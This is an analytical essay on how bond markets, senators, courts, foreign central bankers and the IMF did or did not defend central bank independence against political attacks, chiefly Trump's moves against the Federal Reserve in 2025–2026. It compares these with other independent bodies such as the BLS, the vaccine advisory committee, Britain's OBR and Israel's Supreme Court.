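On 25 August 2025 Trump announced that he was dismissing Lisa Cook, one of the Federal Reserve's seven governors, over allegations about her mortgage applications, which she denied. The next day the 30-year Treasury yield rose by a few hundredths of a percentage point and the two-year yield fell slightly. This is consistent with investors expecting lower rates soon and more inflation later, but the moves were too small for voters to notice. Shares ended the day higher. Trump did not back down, and his administration took the case to the Supreme Court.

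In January 2026 the Justice Department served the Federal Reserve with subpoenas, and on 11 January Powell said publicly that it had threatened him with criminal charges. Berenberg, a German bank, quoted his explanation that the threat was a consequence of the Fed setting rates by its "best assessment of what will serve the public". The bank's economists repeated their warning that a more political Fed could mean higher long-term borrowing rates and a weaker dollar. *'Sell America' trade is revived by Trump's latest Fed attack*, by Carson, Vishnoi and Hsu for Bloomberg, reported that the dollar, Treasuries and share futures all fell on the Monday after Powell's statement, but that the declines were "relatively small". Markets moved less than they had during an hour of rumour the previous July.

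The market's response to later events in 2026 is harder to read. *The Fed Independence Crisis* (2026), an unsigned blog post that credits CNBC, reports that on 15 April Trump said he would dismiss Powell if he stayed on as a governor after his term as chair ended in May. The post claims that the conflict had added a risk premium to American shares, but this is difficult to check because other things were moving prices that spring. *Why the February CBO Baseline Debt Will Be Off*, a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, says that the war between the United States and Iran had pushed up interest rates, and allows for ten-year yields about 0.2 points higher. That is more than yields moved after any of the attacks on the Federal Reserve.

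Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice, now chairs the Federal Reserve and has promised to be implacable about inflation. In September 2026, *Lessons of history as ECB and Fed decide interest rate moves*, from OMFIF, a think tank that follows central banks, discussed the possibility that he would raise the rate that month. Trump had said on 31 August that Warsh "will do what he has to do", a milder response than Powell could have expected. Trump may have held back out of respect for the bond market, or because he had appointed Warsh himself and could no longer blame the rate on a chair he disliked.

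### What happens on an ordinary day of pressure

Many things move yields on any given day, so a few dramatic days can mislead. Event studies address this by averaging over many attacks. The longest is *Quantifying Political Pressure on Central Banks* by Baretti, Collodel and Zacché (2026). They collected Reuters reports from 1988 to 2025 that mentioned politicians together with the Federal Reserve and its interest-rate policy. Three language models sorted the reports, and the economists kept a label when at least two models agreed. This left 579 cases of officeholders publicly pressing the Federal Reserve, 508 for easier money and 71 for tighter money.

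They then looked at federal funds futures, contracts whose prices reflect the interest rate that traders expect the Federal Reserve to set. After allowing for the state of the economy, the Federal Reserve's own announcements and major employment figures, they found that each additional report of pressure for easier money was associated with a fall of 0.93 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in the rate expected for the current month. This is equivalent to a rise of nearly 4 percentage points in the chance of a quarter-point cut. The effect shrank for each later month and was undetectable beyond about three months. To check whether general news about the Federal Reserve was responsible, they replaced the reports of pressure with random samples of reports in which a politician had merely talked about the Federal Reserve, and the effect disappeared.

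Longer-term yields, which should rise if investors fear for the central bank's independence, did not detectably change at any maturity from two to thirty years. Inflation compensation, the payment investors ask for to cover future inflation, did not detectably change either, nor did the expected volatility of shares and bonds. The dollar weakened by about 0.04 percent against the euro.

When a president complains, investors therefore tend to expect that he will get a little of what he wants. Expected short rates fall and long rates don't rise to penalize him, so the market comes close to encouraging him. The pressure may even work. On days with more pressure, futures prices moved closer to the rate that the Federal Reserve eventually set, as they would if it had given way slightly. But Baretti and colleagues point out that politicians ask for lower rates when the economy is weak, and the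 central bank tends to cut then anyway.

Only the president's statements had a detectable effect, not those of Treasury secretaries or members of Congress. The effect was larger outside Trump's two terms, at 1.58 basis points, perhaps because investors stop paying attention to a president who complains nearly every day.

Bianchi, Kind and Kung (2020) reached a similar result for Trump's first term by looking at a short window around each tweet that criticised the Federal Reserve. Their working paper, *Threats to central bank independence*, puts the cumulative fall in expected policy rates at about 10 basis points on average, and 18.5 at the longest horizon. The published version, by Bianchi, Gomez Cram and colleagues (2023) under the same title, reports that the tweets also raised share prices and lowered long-term Treasury yields, which reduced the government's long-term borrowing costs.

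One warning sign appeared in another version of Bianchi, Kind and Kung's working paper, *Threats to Central Bank Independence*, which found that the tweets had also raised breakeven inflation (a measure of the inflation bond investors expect) and spreads linked to the risk of financial instability. Baretti and colleagues, who had a much longer record but only daily prices, found no such rise.

Trump's second term may be different. *Political Pressure on the Fed*, a Bundesbank working paper of February 2026 by Ivan Frankovic and Sören Karau, draws on his posts on Truth Social, his own social network. According to Baretti and colleagues' summary of its preliminary results, investors still expected lower short-term interest rates after he intervened, but also marked down American assets more widely. Shares, oil and the dollar fell, while gold and expected volatility rose.

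The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Baretti and colleagues average over eight administrations, and even in the year they share with Frankovic and Karau they count many more days of pressure (70 against 31, with 22 in both counts). Frankovic and Karau cover only that year, when Trump was also raising tariffs. Their result is the best sign that investors have begun to treat attacks on the Federal Reserve as a danger to the country's assets, but it needs to be confirmed on more than 31 days.

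The long study also reveals little about the attacks that matter most, because it counts a passing remark about interest rates the same as an attempt to dismiss a governor, and there are hundreds of remarks for every dismissal. Its average mainly reflects how investors react to presidential complaints. Daily prices would also not show damage that builds up slowly. Isabel Schnabel, a member of the ECB's executive board, warned of such damage in a May 2026 lecture, arguing that political attacks could weaken the anchor for long-term inflation expectations (Schnabel 2026). She described the harm as coming from growing doubt that the institution can act free of politics, which need not arise on any single day.

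### When investors expect the attack to fail

Small market moves are hard to interpret because investors price in what they think will happen next. Suppose long-term yields would rise by a full percentage point if the president took over the Federal Reserve, and suppose he would give up if they rose by 0.3 points. Investors who think he has an even chance of success should demand about 0.5 points more yield. But if yields rose that far, he would give up, yields would fall back, and anyone who had sold bonds would have sold at a low price. Investors who foresee this do not sell, so yields stay where they are and the president sees no reason to stop.

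So if investors expect the threat of higher yields to stop the president, yields may not rise, and he gets no warning. This example has no stable outcome. The most likely result is a modest rise in yields that leaves the president unsure how much further they could go and investors unsure whether he will stop.

Investors may also expect somebody else to stop the president. In January 2026, the geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor judged it unlikely that the Supreme Court would sharply increase the government's power to dismiss governors (*U.S. Fed Independence*, 2026). It concluded that the Federal Reserve would stay independent, which limited the risk of serious financial instability. The court did not rule until June, but anyone who shared this view in January was already counting on the judges and had little reason to sell bonds, however alarming the subpoenas were.

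A calm market could thus mean that investors trust the courts, that they expect the president to retreat, or that they do not much care who sets interest rates. We cannot tell which from yields alone. If investors were mostly relying on judges, the bond market was not defending the Federal Reserve in January 2026 and would have started to do so only after the courts had failed to protect it.

The threat of higher yields may deter politicians even when yields are calm, as long as they believe in it. In March 2026 the economist Kenneth Rogoff told a meeting of Japan's government economic council that disregarding central bank independence could push long-term yields higher than the country could afford. Prime minister Takaichi had been pressing the Bank of Japan to stop raising rates, as Baretti and colleagues recount. Finance ministers can make the same argument in private, and if it persuades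 a leader not to attack the central bank, event studies will not capture its effect.

Some leaders persist even when markets react badly. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021 and pushed for lower interest rates while prices were rising. The lira lost more than 40 percent of its value against the dollar in 2021 alone. Official inflation passed 80 percent in 2022, but he kept to the policy until after he won re-election in May 2023.

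Erdoğan's case suggests that investors would probably also react severely if an American president took over the Federal Reserve, though the dollar's place in world trade might soften or delay the reaction. It is much less certain that this prospect restrains American presidents. Trump drew back within a day of the sharp market moves of April and July 2025, as he would have if they had deterred him, but advisers and senators were also objecting. He pressed on against Cook when the market barely reacted. The threat of a bond market reaction probably deters most presidents from an outright takeover of the Federal Reserve, but it has done very little to prevent a long campaign of threats and lawsuits that stops short of one.

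## Legislators, fellow central bankers and international bodies

Bond investors did little to stop the lawsuits and subpoenas of 2025 and 2026, but others can make it harder to attack a central bank. A senator can refuse to confirm a president's nominees. Where a treaty allows it, a central bank can go to court over a government's treatment of another central bank's governor. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that cannot pay their bills abroad, can withhold loans.

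### A senator who withheld his vote

In July 2025, after Trump privately told House conservatives that he was inclined to fire Powell, two senior Republican senators objected. Quartz's *Key GOP senator warns of bond-market backlash if Trump fires Powell* reports that Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a member of the Senate Banking Committee, warned of a long legal battle and of economic harm like "the disruptions we briefly saw in U.S. Treasury and dollar markets yesterday". He added that this would endanger the economic progress he credited to Trump. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said he thought the markets wanted an independent Federal Reserve.

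By pointing to investors, both men could oppose the president without saying that he was wrong about interest rates. They also kept attention on a brief market move, most of which had reversed by the time Tillis cited it. But neither threatened to do anything. In September, three weeks after Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, Tillis voted to put Stephen Miran on the Federal Reserve's board, although Miran was only on leave from his job as the president's chief economic adviser. The Senate confirmed Miran by 48 votes to 47.

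Tillis went further after the Justice Department's subpoenas of January 2026. Powell (2026) said in *Statement from Federal Reserve Chair Jerome H. Powell* that they concerned his Senate testimony about the renovation of the Fed's offices. On the evening of Powell's statement, Tillis said he would oppose every nominee to the Federal Reserve until the matter was over. According to Roll Call's *Tillis to oppose all Fed nominees over Powell investigation* (2026), Republicans had 13 seats on the committee and Democrats 11, so a single Republican could produce a tie and stall a nomination. On 30 January Tillis (2026) called Warsh a qualified nominee for chair but still refused to support him.

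This refusal put Trump under time pressure because Powell's term as chair ended on 15 May. Powell had stayed on as temporary chair in 2022 when the Senate was slow to confirm him for a second term, so a long delay might have left Trump with the chair he wanted to replace. In late April, the Justice Department dropped the investigation, and Axios' *Tillis will support Warsh, clearing way for Trump's Fed pick* (2026) reported that this met Tillis's conditions. As Tillis described the terms, the Fed's inspector general would examine the renovation, and a criminal referral from the inspector general could reopen the case.

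Tillis's use of his vote is the clearest case in 2025 and 2026 of someone making Trump face consequences for an attack on the Federal Reserve. Its effect is hard to judge, because a federal judge had already quashed the subpoenas and the Justice Department may have been abandoning a case it was losing. However, the department kept the option of appealing the ruling and dropped the investigation itself, as Tillis had asked, so his vote probably at least hastened its end.

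Tillis was also unusual among senators because he had already announced his retirement, so Trump could not threaten him with a rival at the next election. Kohn (2026), a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, called Congress's overall response limited and troubling. He thinks legislators in both parties generally understand the case for independence, but many Republicans are reluctant to challenge the president, and Democrats have not always been comfortable with a central bank that puts stable prices first.

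In July 2025 Tillis talked about markets. The following January he objected that prosecutors were intimidating an official, an objection a senator could make for any independent body, including an AI value authority. Nobody knows whether he would have held up a major nomination for a body whose troubles had never affected Treasury bond prices.

### Former officials, bankers and foreign governors

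In September 2025, former Federal Reserve chairs and Treasury secretaries filed a brief with the Supreme Court in Cook's case, which Kohn recommends as a good summary of the argument for independent central banks. In January 2026, thirteen former officials and other economists condemned the investigation of Powell. According to Quartz, they included the three living former chairs, Alan Greenspan, Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen, and people who had served presidents of both parties. Bloomberg Law's *Former Fed Chairs, Treasury Secretaries Condemn Powell Probe* (2026) quotes them comparing the investigation to how monetary policy is made in "emerging markets with weak institutions" and warning of the consequences for inflation.

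Former officials can supply arguments to judges, and they can make it easier for a Republican senator to object by showing that former Republican appointees agree with him. But they cannot vote on a nominee or raise the government's borrowing costs, so their influence depends on somebody else being willing to act.

Posen expected bankers to be the central bank's main protectors, and the heads of the largest American banks spoke up. Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan Chase, warned in July 2025 that interfering with the Federal Reserve could backfire, and in January 2026 that it would raise inflation expectations and probably interest rates. If the banks did more than speak, they did it in private. They may have had a reason to be careful, since regulators were loosening rules on how much capital banks must hold.

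On 13 January, eleven senior central bankers declared their "full solidarity" with Powell. The list in the Bank of England's *International central bankers on the statement by Federal Reserve Chair Powell* (2026) includes the heads of the ECB and of the central banks of Britain, Canada, Australia, Switzerland, Sweden, Denmark, South Korea and Brazil. Two more signed for the Bank for International Settlements, which provides banking services to central banks. The governor of the Bank of Japan was not on the list. Reuters' *Global central bank chiefs defend Fed's Powell after Trump threat* (2026) called the statement unprecedented.

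These central bankers had good reason to worry, because they hold large reserves in dollars and a politicised Federal Reserve could reduce what those reserves buy. They are also well organised, but they had almost no way to hurt Trump. Selling some of their Treasury bonds would push down the value of the rest, and several of them rely on the Federal Reserve to lend them dollars in a financial crisis. They are better described as allies than defenders. The Justice Department kept its investigation open for three months after they spoke.

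### How EU law protected Latvia's governor

European central bankers can do more when the governor in trouble runs a central bank in the European Union. Latvia uses the euro, so the governor of its central bank sits on the ECB's Governing Council, which sets interest rates for the euro area. In February 2018 Latvia's Anti-Corruption Office arrested the governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, on suspicion that he had sought and accepted a bribe to help a private bank. It released him but barred him from working as governor and from leaving the country without permission. He challenged both restrictions in a Riga court, which rejected his case within four days.

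Someone who thinks a national measure breaks EU law usually has to go to a national court, which can then refer a question to the EU's Court of Justice. Smits (2020), in *A National Measure Annulled by the European Court of Justice*, explains that central bank governors have a more direct route. Article 14.2 of the ECB's statute, which has the same force as the EU treaties, gives governors a term of at least five years. A member state may dismiss a governor only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions for doing the job. The governor or the ECB's Governing Council may challenge the dismissal at the Court of Justice within two months. The provision had existed since 1993, but the court had never ruled on it before the case Smits discusses.

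Rimšēvičs sued in March 2018. The ECB also sued three weeks later, because it was missing one of its decision-makers. In July the court's vice-president ordered Latvia to let Rimšēvičs name somebody to take his place on the Governing Council. The vice-president reasoned that a governor's long absence could do the ECB serious and irreparable harm, since it affects both the quorum and how well the council represents the whole euro area.

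Latvia argued that Article 14.2 did not apply because it had suspended Rimšēvičs, not dismissed him, and that the court should not interfere in a criminal investigation. The judges disagreed, pointing out that a government could use a temporary ban to put pressure on a governor, and could escape the rule by imposing one ban after another. Latvian law allowed this ban to last 22 months, possibly until the end of Rimšēvičs's term.

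The court's adviser on the case, Advocate General Kokott, thought the court could only declare that Latvia had broken EU law, and that Latvia would then have to lift the ban itself. The judges instead annulled the ban directly. They reasoned that the protection would otherwise depend on the national authorities it was meant to restrain.

In February 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled Latvia's suspension of its central bank governor for lack of evidence. According to the court's *The Court annuls the decision suspending the Governor of the Central Bank* (2019), Latvia's written case contained no evidence of bribery, and neither did the documents behind the suspension, which the court's president requested at the hearing. Latvia's prime minister, Krišjānis Kariņš, told the news agency LETA that the ruling had surprised the country's lawyers (*Eu Court's Ruling in Rimsevics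 Case Was Unexpected Precedent*).

This is the best example of a defender that relies on law, because the ECB needed neither a market reaction nor a friendly politician. But it was an easy test in one respect, since the ban came from anti-corruption investigators and a Latvian government could not have lowered interest rates by removing one member of a large council. The ruling also took a year, which left Rimšēvičs only about ten months in office.

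In 2019 the court asked only whether Latvia had shown enough evidence to suspend Rimšēvičs, and it left the question of his guilt to the Latvian courts. They have since found him guilty, and Daily Baltic's *Appeals court upholds prison sentences in Rimšēvičs bribery case* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld a six-year prison sentence on 1 September 2026. He denies the charges. The conviction does not prove the 2019 ruling wrong, but voters may find it hard to see the value of a rule that put a man later convicted of bribery back in charge of their central bank.

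The rule exists because countries that wanted the euro had to accept it, and it binds nobody outside the European Union. No foreign court could hear a similar complaint about Cook or Powell, and Congress can change the law that protects them without asking any other country.

### Loans that depend on the central bank law

The IMF pays out a loan in instalments and reviews the borrower's policies along the way. It can ask the government to change the central bank law before the loan starts or before a review. The IMF's money often goes to the borrower's central bank, so its staff check that bank's accounts, controls and legal autonomy. A minister who controlled the bank could misuse the reserves or misreport them.

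*IMF Conditionality and Central Bank Independence* (2019), by Andreas Kern, Bernhard Reinsberg and Matthias Rau-Göhring, is the main study of how IMF loan conditions affect central bank independence. They examined up to 124 countries between 1980 and 2012 and found that central banks gained legal independence where loans came with conditions aimed specifically at them. Some governments may have wanted the reform anyway and blamed the IMF for it, so it is unclear from the figures how much of the change came from IMF pressure.

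Ukraine shows how international pressure works after legal reform. It strengthened its central bank's independence in 2015, during an IMF programme. In July 2020, three weeks after the IMF had approved a new loan of about $5 billion, the governor, Yakiv Smolii, resigned and complained of systematic political pressure. The government called off a bond sale within days. The IMF did not pay the next instalment until November 2021, partly because of other concerns, and Smolii did not return as governor.

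In December 2011 the IMF and the European Commission broke off preparatory talks on a loan to Hungary because of a bill that would weaken its central bank. They did not open formal negotiations until the government agreed to amend the law in 2012. Hungary never took the loan, and when the central bank governor's term ended in 2013, the government appointed its economy minister to the post.

A lender has this kind of influence only while a government needs the money. The United States does not need to borrow from the IMF, and it has enough votes there to block the most important decisions. The IMF can therefore do the most for central banks in countries already in trouble, and very little for the Federal Reserve.

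### What central bankers learn from each other

Central banks also gain independence because central bankers persuade each other that they should have it. In *Priests of Prosperity* (2016), the political scientist Juliet Johnson described how this happened in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Officials there had little experience of central banking in a market economy when communism collapsed. Western central banks and the IMF ran courses for them, sent advisers and invited them on visits. The officials learned techniques such as forecasting inflation, and came to believe that a central bank should aim at stable prices and keep politicians out. Many then helped to write those principles into their countries' laws.

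This gives a governor a professional community whose respect is worth having, and Tucker's argument about officials and esteem depends on such a community. It also explains how eleven central bankers could agree on a statement about Powell within two days.

But Johnson found that the training had converted central bankers far more thoroughly than it had the politicians and voters around them. After the 2008 financial crisis discredited some of what they had learned, governments in the region could turn on central banks that had stronger ties abroad than at home. A network like this produces people who want independence, and it can embarrass a government that takes independence away, but it cannot win them a vote in parliament.

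### Control through appointments

A leader who cannot dismiss a central banker can wait for the term to end and choose the next one. The seven members of the Federal Reserve's board serve fourteen-year terms, and one term ends every second January. A president who serves eight years can therefore fill four seats, a majority, even if nobody leaves early. The board also approves the presidents of the twelve regional Reserve Banks, who share the other five votes on interest rates, and it can remove them for cause.

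Trump had appointed two of the current governors in his first term, and Warsh became his third appointee. If Powell left the board before his seat expires in January 2028, Trump could appoint a fourth. According to Axios, Powell said in March 2026 that he would not leave until the investigation was "well and truly over, with transparency and finality". The investigation, which Powell had called a pretext for influencing interest rates, had given him a reason to stay and keep voting on them.

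Many other governments seem to have used appointments to regain control that the law had taken from them. Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, examined 317 governor appointments in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. They scored each new governor's independence using their ties to the government, how the international press described the appointment, and a survey of local economists, which 262 of 587 answered.

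Governors did not become more independent on average as the laws improved. Where a central bank had gained the freedom to set its own policy, reforms meant to shield the governor were associated with more political appointments. The economists call this a seesaw effect. A minister who can no longer order a rate cut has a stronger reason to choose a governor who will cut rates without being told. The effect was weaker in countries that were in an IMF programme or trying to join the European Union, so outside pressure probably helps while it lasts.

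A rise of one standard deviation in a governor's independence score went with inflation 0.46 percentage points lower and a 4.1-point lower chance of a sovereign debt crisis. Ioannidou and colleagues warn that the link may arise because governments appoint loyalists when inflation and debts are already high. The scores may also be biased, because many of the economists knew the governors' later records and may have remembered the successful ones as more independent.

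Investors react only slightly to these appointments. When a government named a governor who scored one standard deviation higher, its bonds returned an extra 0.12 percent over 11 days. For a typical ten-year bond, that lowers the yield by roughly 0.015 percentage points, about a seventh of the rise in the 30-year Treasury yield during the rumours about Powell in July 2025. A government that chooses a loyal governor can expect its borrowing costs to rise by a similarly small amount.

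Legislators find appointments hard to oppose too, because in a democracy elected leaders are supposed to choose these officials. Kohn describes appointments as the way they properly assert control over the central bank in the long run. The Senate confirmed Warsh by 54 votes to 45, which Treasury & Risk's *Senate confirms Warsh to lead Fed in narrowest ever vote* (2026) attributes partly to Democrats' fears that he would give Trump the rapid rate cuts he wanted. Tillis, who had done more than any other senator to protect Powell, called Warsh an outstanding nominee. A senator who suspects that a nominee will be too obedient has to make the case before the nominee has set any interest rates. Presidents themselves often guess wrong, as Trump did when he first nominated Powell as chair in 2017.

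## Independent bodies that had other defenders or none

Trump has dismissed officials at many independent bodies besides the Federal Reserve, and most of those bodies have no bond investors to defend them. If defenders matter, these bodies should have fared worse than the Fed. On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled on whether the president could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, and whether he could remove Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve. The two rulings allow an unusually close comparison because the same judges issued them on the same day.

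### Two rulings on the same day

Five commissioners run the FTC, each for a seven-year term. By law the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld that protection in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*, after Franklin Roosevelt removed a commissioner. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, citing only his administration's priorities.

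In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices voted to overrule that decision. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who must be able to remove anyone who uses it on his behalf. The FTC writes binding rules, sues companies and collects penalties in the billions, and Roberts had no doubt that this was executive power. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, expected dozens of other commissions to come under the president's control, including those for nuclear power and consumer products.

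Roberts also wrote the opinion in Cook's case, in which the court reached the opposite result by five votes to four. This was only an interim ruling, in which the justices refused to suspend the lower courts' order letting Cook stay in office while she challenged her dismissal.

In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Roberts relied on history and on the Federal Reserve's statute. He traced American central banking back to 1781. Congress had printed so much money that the currency was almost worthless, and that year it chartered a bank that private shareholders controlled. Shareholders also chose 20 of the 25 directors of the Second Bank of the United States, founded in 1816. Roberts concluded that the founders wanted to keep monetary policy away from politicians, and that the Federal Reserve continues their tradition.

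The statute lets the president remove governors only "for cause". The Supreme Court held in 1901 that officials with fixed terms must hear the charges against them and have a chance to answer before they are removed. Trump posted on social media that Cook must resign, linking to a news article, and dismissed her five days later. Roberts wrote that this did not meet even that modest standard. He added that judges may review a president's reasons and should ask how serious the alleged misconduct is, how closely it relates to the governor's duties, and whether the president merely wants a more congenial replacement.

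Roberts noted that the ruling left Trump free to try again to dismiss Cook if he gave proper notice. The AP news agency reported that Trump promised the same day to take "appropriate action immediately", and legal experts told the agency that he could dismiss her again after a bare-bones hearing. He does not appear to have done so by early October 2026. The lower courts still have to decide whether the mortgage allegations are true and, if so, whether they amount to cause.

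### Whether market risk swayed the judges

The idea of an exception for the Federal Reserve is older than Trump's attacks on it. The Supreme Court raised the possibility in a footnote to a 2020 case. It went further in May 2025, in an emergency order that let Trump keep members of two employment boards out of office while they sued. According to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*, the majority said that the president may remove officials who use his power, "subject to narrow exceptions recognized by our precedents". The dismissed officials had argued that a ruling against them would endanger the Federal Reserve too. The majority disagreed because it saw the Fed as a uniquely structured, quasi-private body in the tradition of the early national banks.

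Justice Elena Kagan objected that the Federal Reserve's independence had the same legal basis as that of the other agencies. If her colleagues wanted to reassure the markets, she wrote, they could simply have followed the 1935 precedent. The ABA Journal reported that the later ruling for Cook was not very surprising, because some justices had signalled an interest in an exception for the Federal Reserve.

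At the hearing in January 2026, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked the government's lawyer, D. John Sauer, how judges should treat economists' warnings that removing Cook could cause a recession. Sauer answered that share prices had risen after Trump dismissed her. He used the market's calm to argue for the president, though that calm may have reflected confidence in the courts.

Some of the opinions refer openly to economic risk. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that he "would not risk destabilizing the U.S. economy" by leaving the Federal Reserve's status uncertain. Roberts gave a similar reason for settling the question at once. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson cited a brief from former Treasury secretaries and others to argue that even the appearance of political control could lead to inflation and panic.

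Roberts and Kavanaugh matter most here because they were the only justices who voted for the president in *Slaughter* and against him in *Cook*. Both mentioned financial stability, but neither said it had decided his vote. Barrett, who had asked about a recession, voted against Cook. She thought the constitutional question lay outside the case and saw a "serious tension" with the *Slaughter* ruling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

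The reasoning in Slaughter's case seems to leave members of the Securities and Exchange Commission unprotected, even though the commission regulates the stock market. This suggests that the justices weren't simply trying to protect bodies that investors care about. Market risk probably made Roberts and Kavanaugh more willing to accept the historical argument, but a body without such a history would have needed a different argument.

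Trump's lawyers argued that removal protection was unconstitutional at most agencies, but did not argue this about the Federal Reserve. Sauer told the justices that he did not dispute the importance of the Fed's independence, "for many of the reasons" that Cook's supporters had given. The government may have feared the markets' reaction, or it may have expected to lose because of the order of May 2025.

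Critics on both sides call the exception unprincipled. Sotomayor described it as "ad hoc" because she could not see why the president needs to control the FTC but not the Federal Reserve. Talking Points Memo, a left-leaning news site, called the pair of rulings "odd baby-splitting". Justice Clarence Thomas would let the president remove the Federal Reserve's governors at will. He pointed out that the early national banks did not set monetary policy, and that the Federal Reserve's designers modeled it on the German Reichsbank.

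The Federal Reserve's independence may also have weakened on 29 June. Kathryn Judge, a law professor at Columbia University, told the AP that it is "not as robust" now that no other agency in Washington shares it. Other agencies and their supporters have less reason to defend a principle that no longer protects them.

The FTC never had much of a defence outside the courts. Each consumer it protects loses little if a president takes it over, and most will never know. Large companies are better organised, but many would be willing to take their complaints about an investigation to the White House.

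### The statistics bureau

Investors do not protect every institution they rely on. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) produces the official American figures for employment and consumer prices. On 1 August 2025 it reported weak hiring in July and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Within hours, Trump claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged and dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. She had a four-year term but no protection against removal.

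Investors had a lot at stake. The US government owes about $2 trillion on bonds whose payments rise with the bureau's consumer price index, so a commissioner who kept that index too low would cause the government to underpay bondholders. Traders also reprice shares and bonds within seconds of each jobs report.

Yet the market reaction gave Trump no reason to regret the dismissal. Share prices fell by 1.6 percent that day and the two-year Treasury yield dropped by about a quarter of a percentage point, but both moves began in the morning, after the weak jobs figures came out. Shares regained most of the loss on the next trading day, and the lower yield meant that the government's borrowing costs were lower after the dismissal than before the jobs report.

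Investors stayed calm partly because the dismissal did not make the figures wrong. Career staff compile them, and a commissioner sees them only once they are nearly finished. A false index would cost bondholders money, but somebody would first have to falsify it. When a president takes control of interest rates, investors can guess which way he will move them and sell at once, but they had no similar trade to make over the statistics bureau.

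Former commissioners protested, including William Beach, whom Trump had appointed in his first term, and so did professional associations of statisticians. They valued the bureau's independence for its own sake and had organisations to speak for them, but they had no way to penalise the president. They may have influenced the choice of successor. Trump nominated E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report. Economists of both parties objected, and the White House withdrew the nomination in September 2025. In January 2026 Trump nominated Brett Matsumoto, an economist at the bureau.

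### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends which vaccines Americans should get and when. Once the government adopts a recommendation, federal law requires most private insurers to pay for the vaccine. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members, who had no protection from removal. He named eight replacements two days later.

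Doctors were well organised and had professional reasons to want an independent committee. The American Medical Association, the largest doctors' organisation, asked Kennedy to reverse the decision, but he did not. Doctors can warn patients and persuade journalists, but they cannot make a health secretary face consequences within days. A fall in vaccination may take years to cause outbreaks, and by then many other people will share the blame.

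So the committee's supporters bypassed it. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own schedule of childhood vaccines. In September 2025 the main association of health insurers promised that its members would keep paying for every vaccine on the old list until the end of 2026. The insurers may have been acting in their own financial interest, because a vaccine usually costs much less than treating the disease. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue joint advice, and several north-eastern states did something similar.

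This kept vaccines available to many people, but it may also have reduced opposition to Kennedy's attack, because parents who could still get free vaccines had less reason to be angry with him. A group that can replace what an independent body does has less need to defend the body, and its members may reasonably prefer the replacement to a long fight. Families in states that followed the new committee had no such substitute.

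Senator Bill Cassidy, a doctor who chairs the Senate health committee, could have penalised Kennedy. He had voted to confirm Kennedy in February 2025 after receiving assurances about vaccine policy. Cassidy criticised the new vaccine committee, but he had already cast the vote that gave him the most influence. Tillis, by contrast, still had nominations to hold up when prosecutors investigated Powell.

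The American Academy of Pediatrics and other groups sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts suspended the new members' appointments and their votes. He found that Kennedy had probably broken the rules for setting up advisory committees. The ruling was preliminary, and by then the new committee had already dropped the advice that every newborn should get a hepatitis B vaccine. Even so, the lawsuit achieved something that public protest had not, though it needed organised plaintiffs with money for lawyers.

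### The British budget office

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the British government's official economic and budget forecasts, so that ministers cannot write flattering ones. On 23 September 2022 the chancellor (the finance minister), Kwasi Kwarteng, announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year, which he planned to fund by borrowing. He declined the OBR's offer to prepare a forecast.

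Investors reacted at once. The pound fell to a record low against the dollar the following Monday. The yield on 30-year gilts (British government bonds) rose from under 4 percent to about 5 percent within a week, and the Bank of England stepped in to buy gilts. Prime Minister Truss and Kwarteng met the head of the OBR on 30 September. Kwarteng lost his job two weeks later, his successor cancelled most of the tax cuts, and Truss announced her resignation on 20 October.

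Bond investors hurt Truss more than they hurt Trump during any of his attacks on the Federal Reserve, but they were reacting to more than her treatment of the OBR. They had also just learned that the government would borrow much more at a time of high inflation. If Truss had ignored the OBR while announcing a balanced budget, they would probably have reacted little. Many pension funds had also borrowed against their gilts and had to sell when prices fell, which pushed prices down further. Bank of England staff later attributed at least half of the fall in gilt prices to this forced selling.

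The missing forecast probably made things worse, because investors had no independent estimate of how much the government would need to borrow. Politicians drew the same conclusion. Under the Budget Responsibility Act 2024, the OBR can publish its own assessment if ministers announce tax or spending changes worth at least 1 percent of national income without asking for a forecast. Parliament could repeal the act with an ordinary vote, but a chancellor who wanted to repeal it would have to explain why to the investors who buy the government's bonds.

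The OBR therefore came out of the episode better protected than before. Its defenders wanted reliable figures on the government's debts, which is close to what they want from a central bank.

### Israel's Supreme Court

Israel's Supreme Court had far more varied defenders, even though it decides some of Israel's most divisive moral and religious questions, such as whether ultra-Orthodox men may avoid military service. Israel has no single written constitution and its parliament has only one chamber, so the court is the main check on a governing majority. In January 2023 the justice minister, Yariv Levin, proposed giving the governing coalition control over choosing judges and letting parliament override the court's rulings.

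Large crowds protested every week for nine months. Technology firms, which bring in about half of Israel's export income, warned that investors would leave, and some firms moved money abroad. Hundreds of reserve pilots and other reservists said they would stop volunteering for duty, a serious threat because the air force depends on reservists who keep flying after their compulsory service.

The pressure peaked in late March, when Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced that he was dismissing his defence minister, Yoav Gallant, who had called for a pause because the dispute was spreading through the army. The main trade union federation called a general strike the next morning, and planes stopped leaving the country's main airport. Netanyahu suspended the plan that evening. The suspension did not depend on bond investors selling, although the currency had weakened during the dispute.

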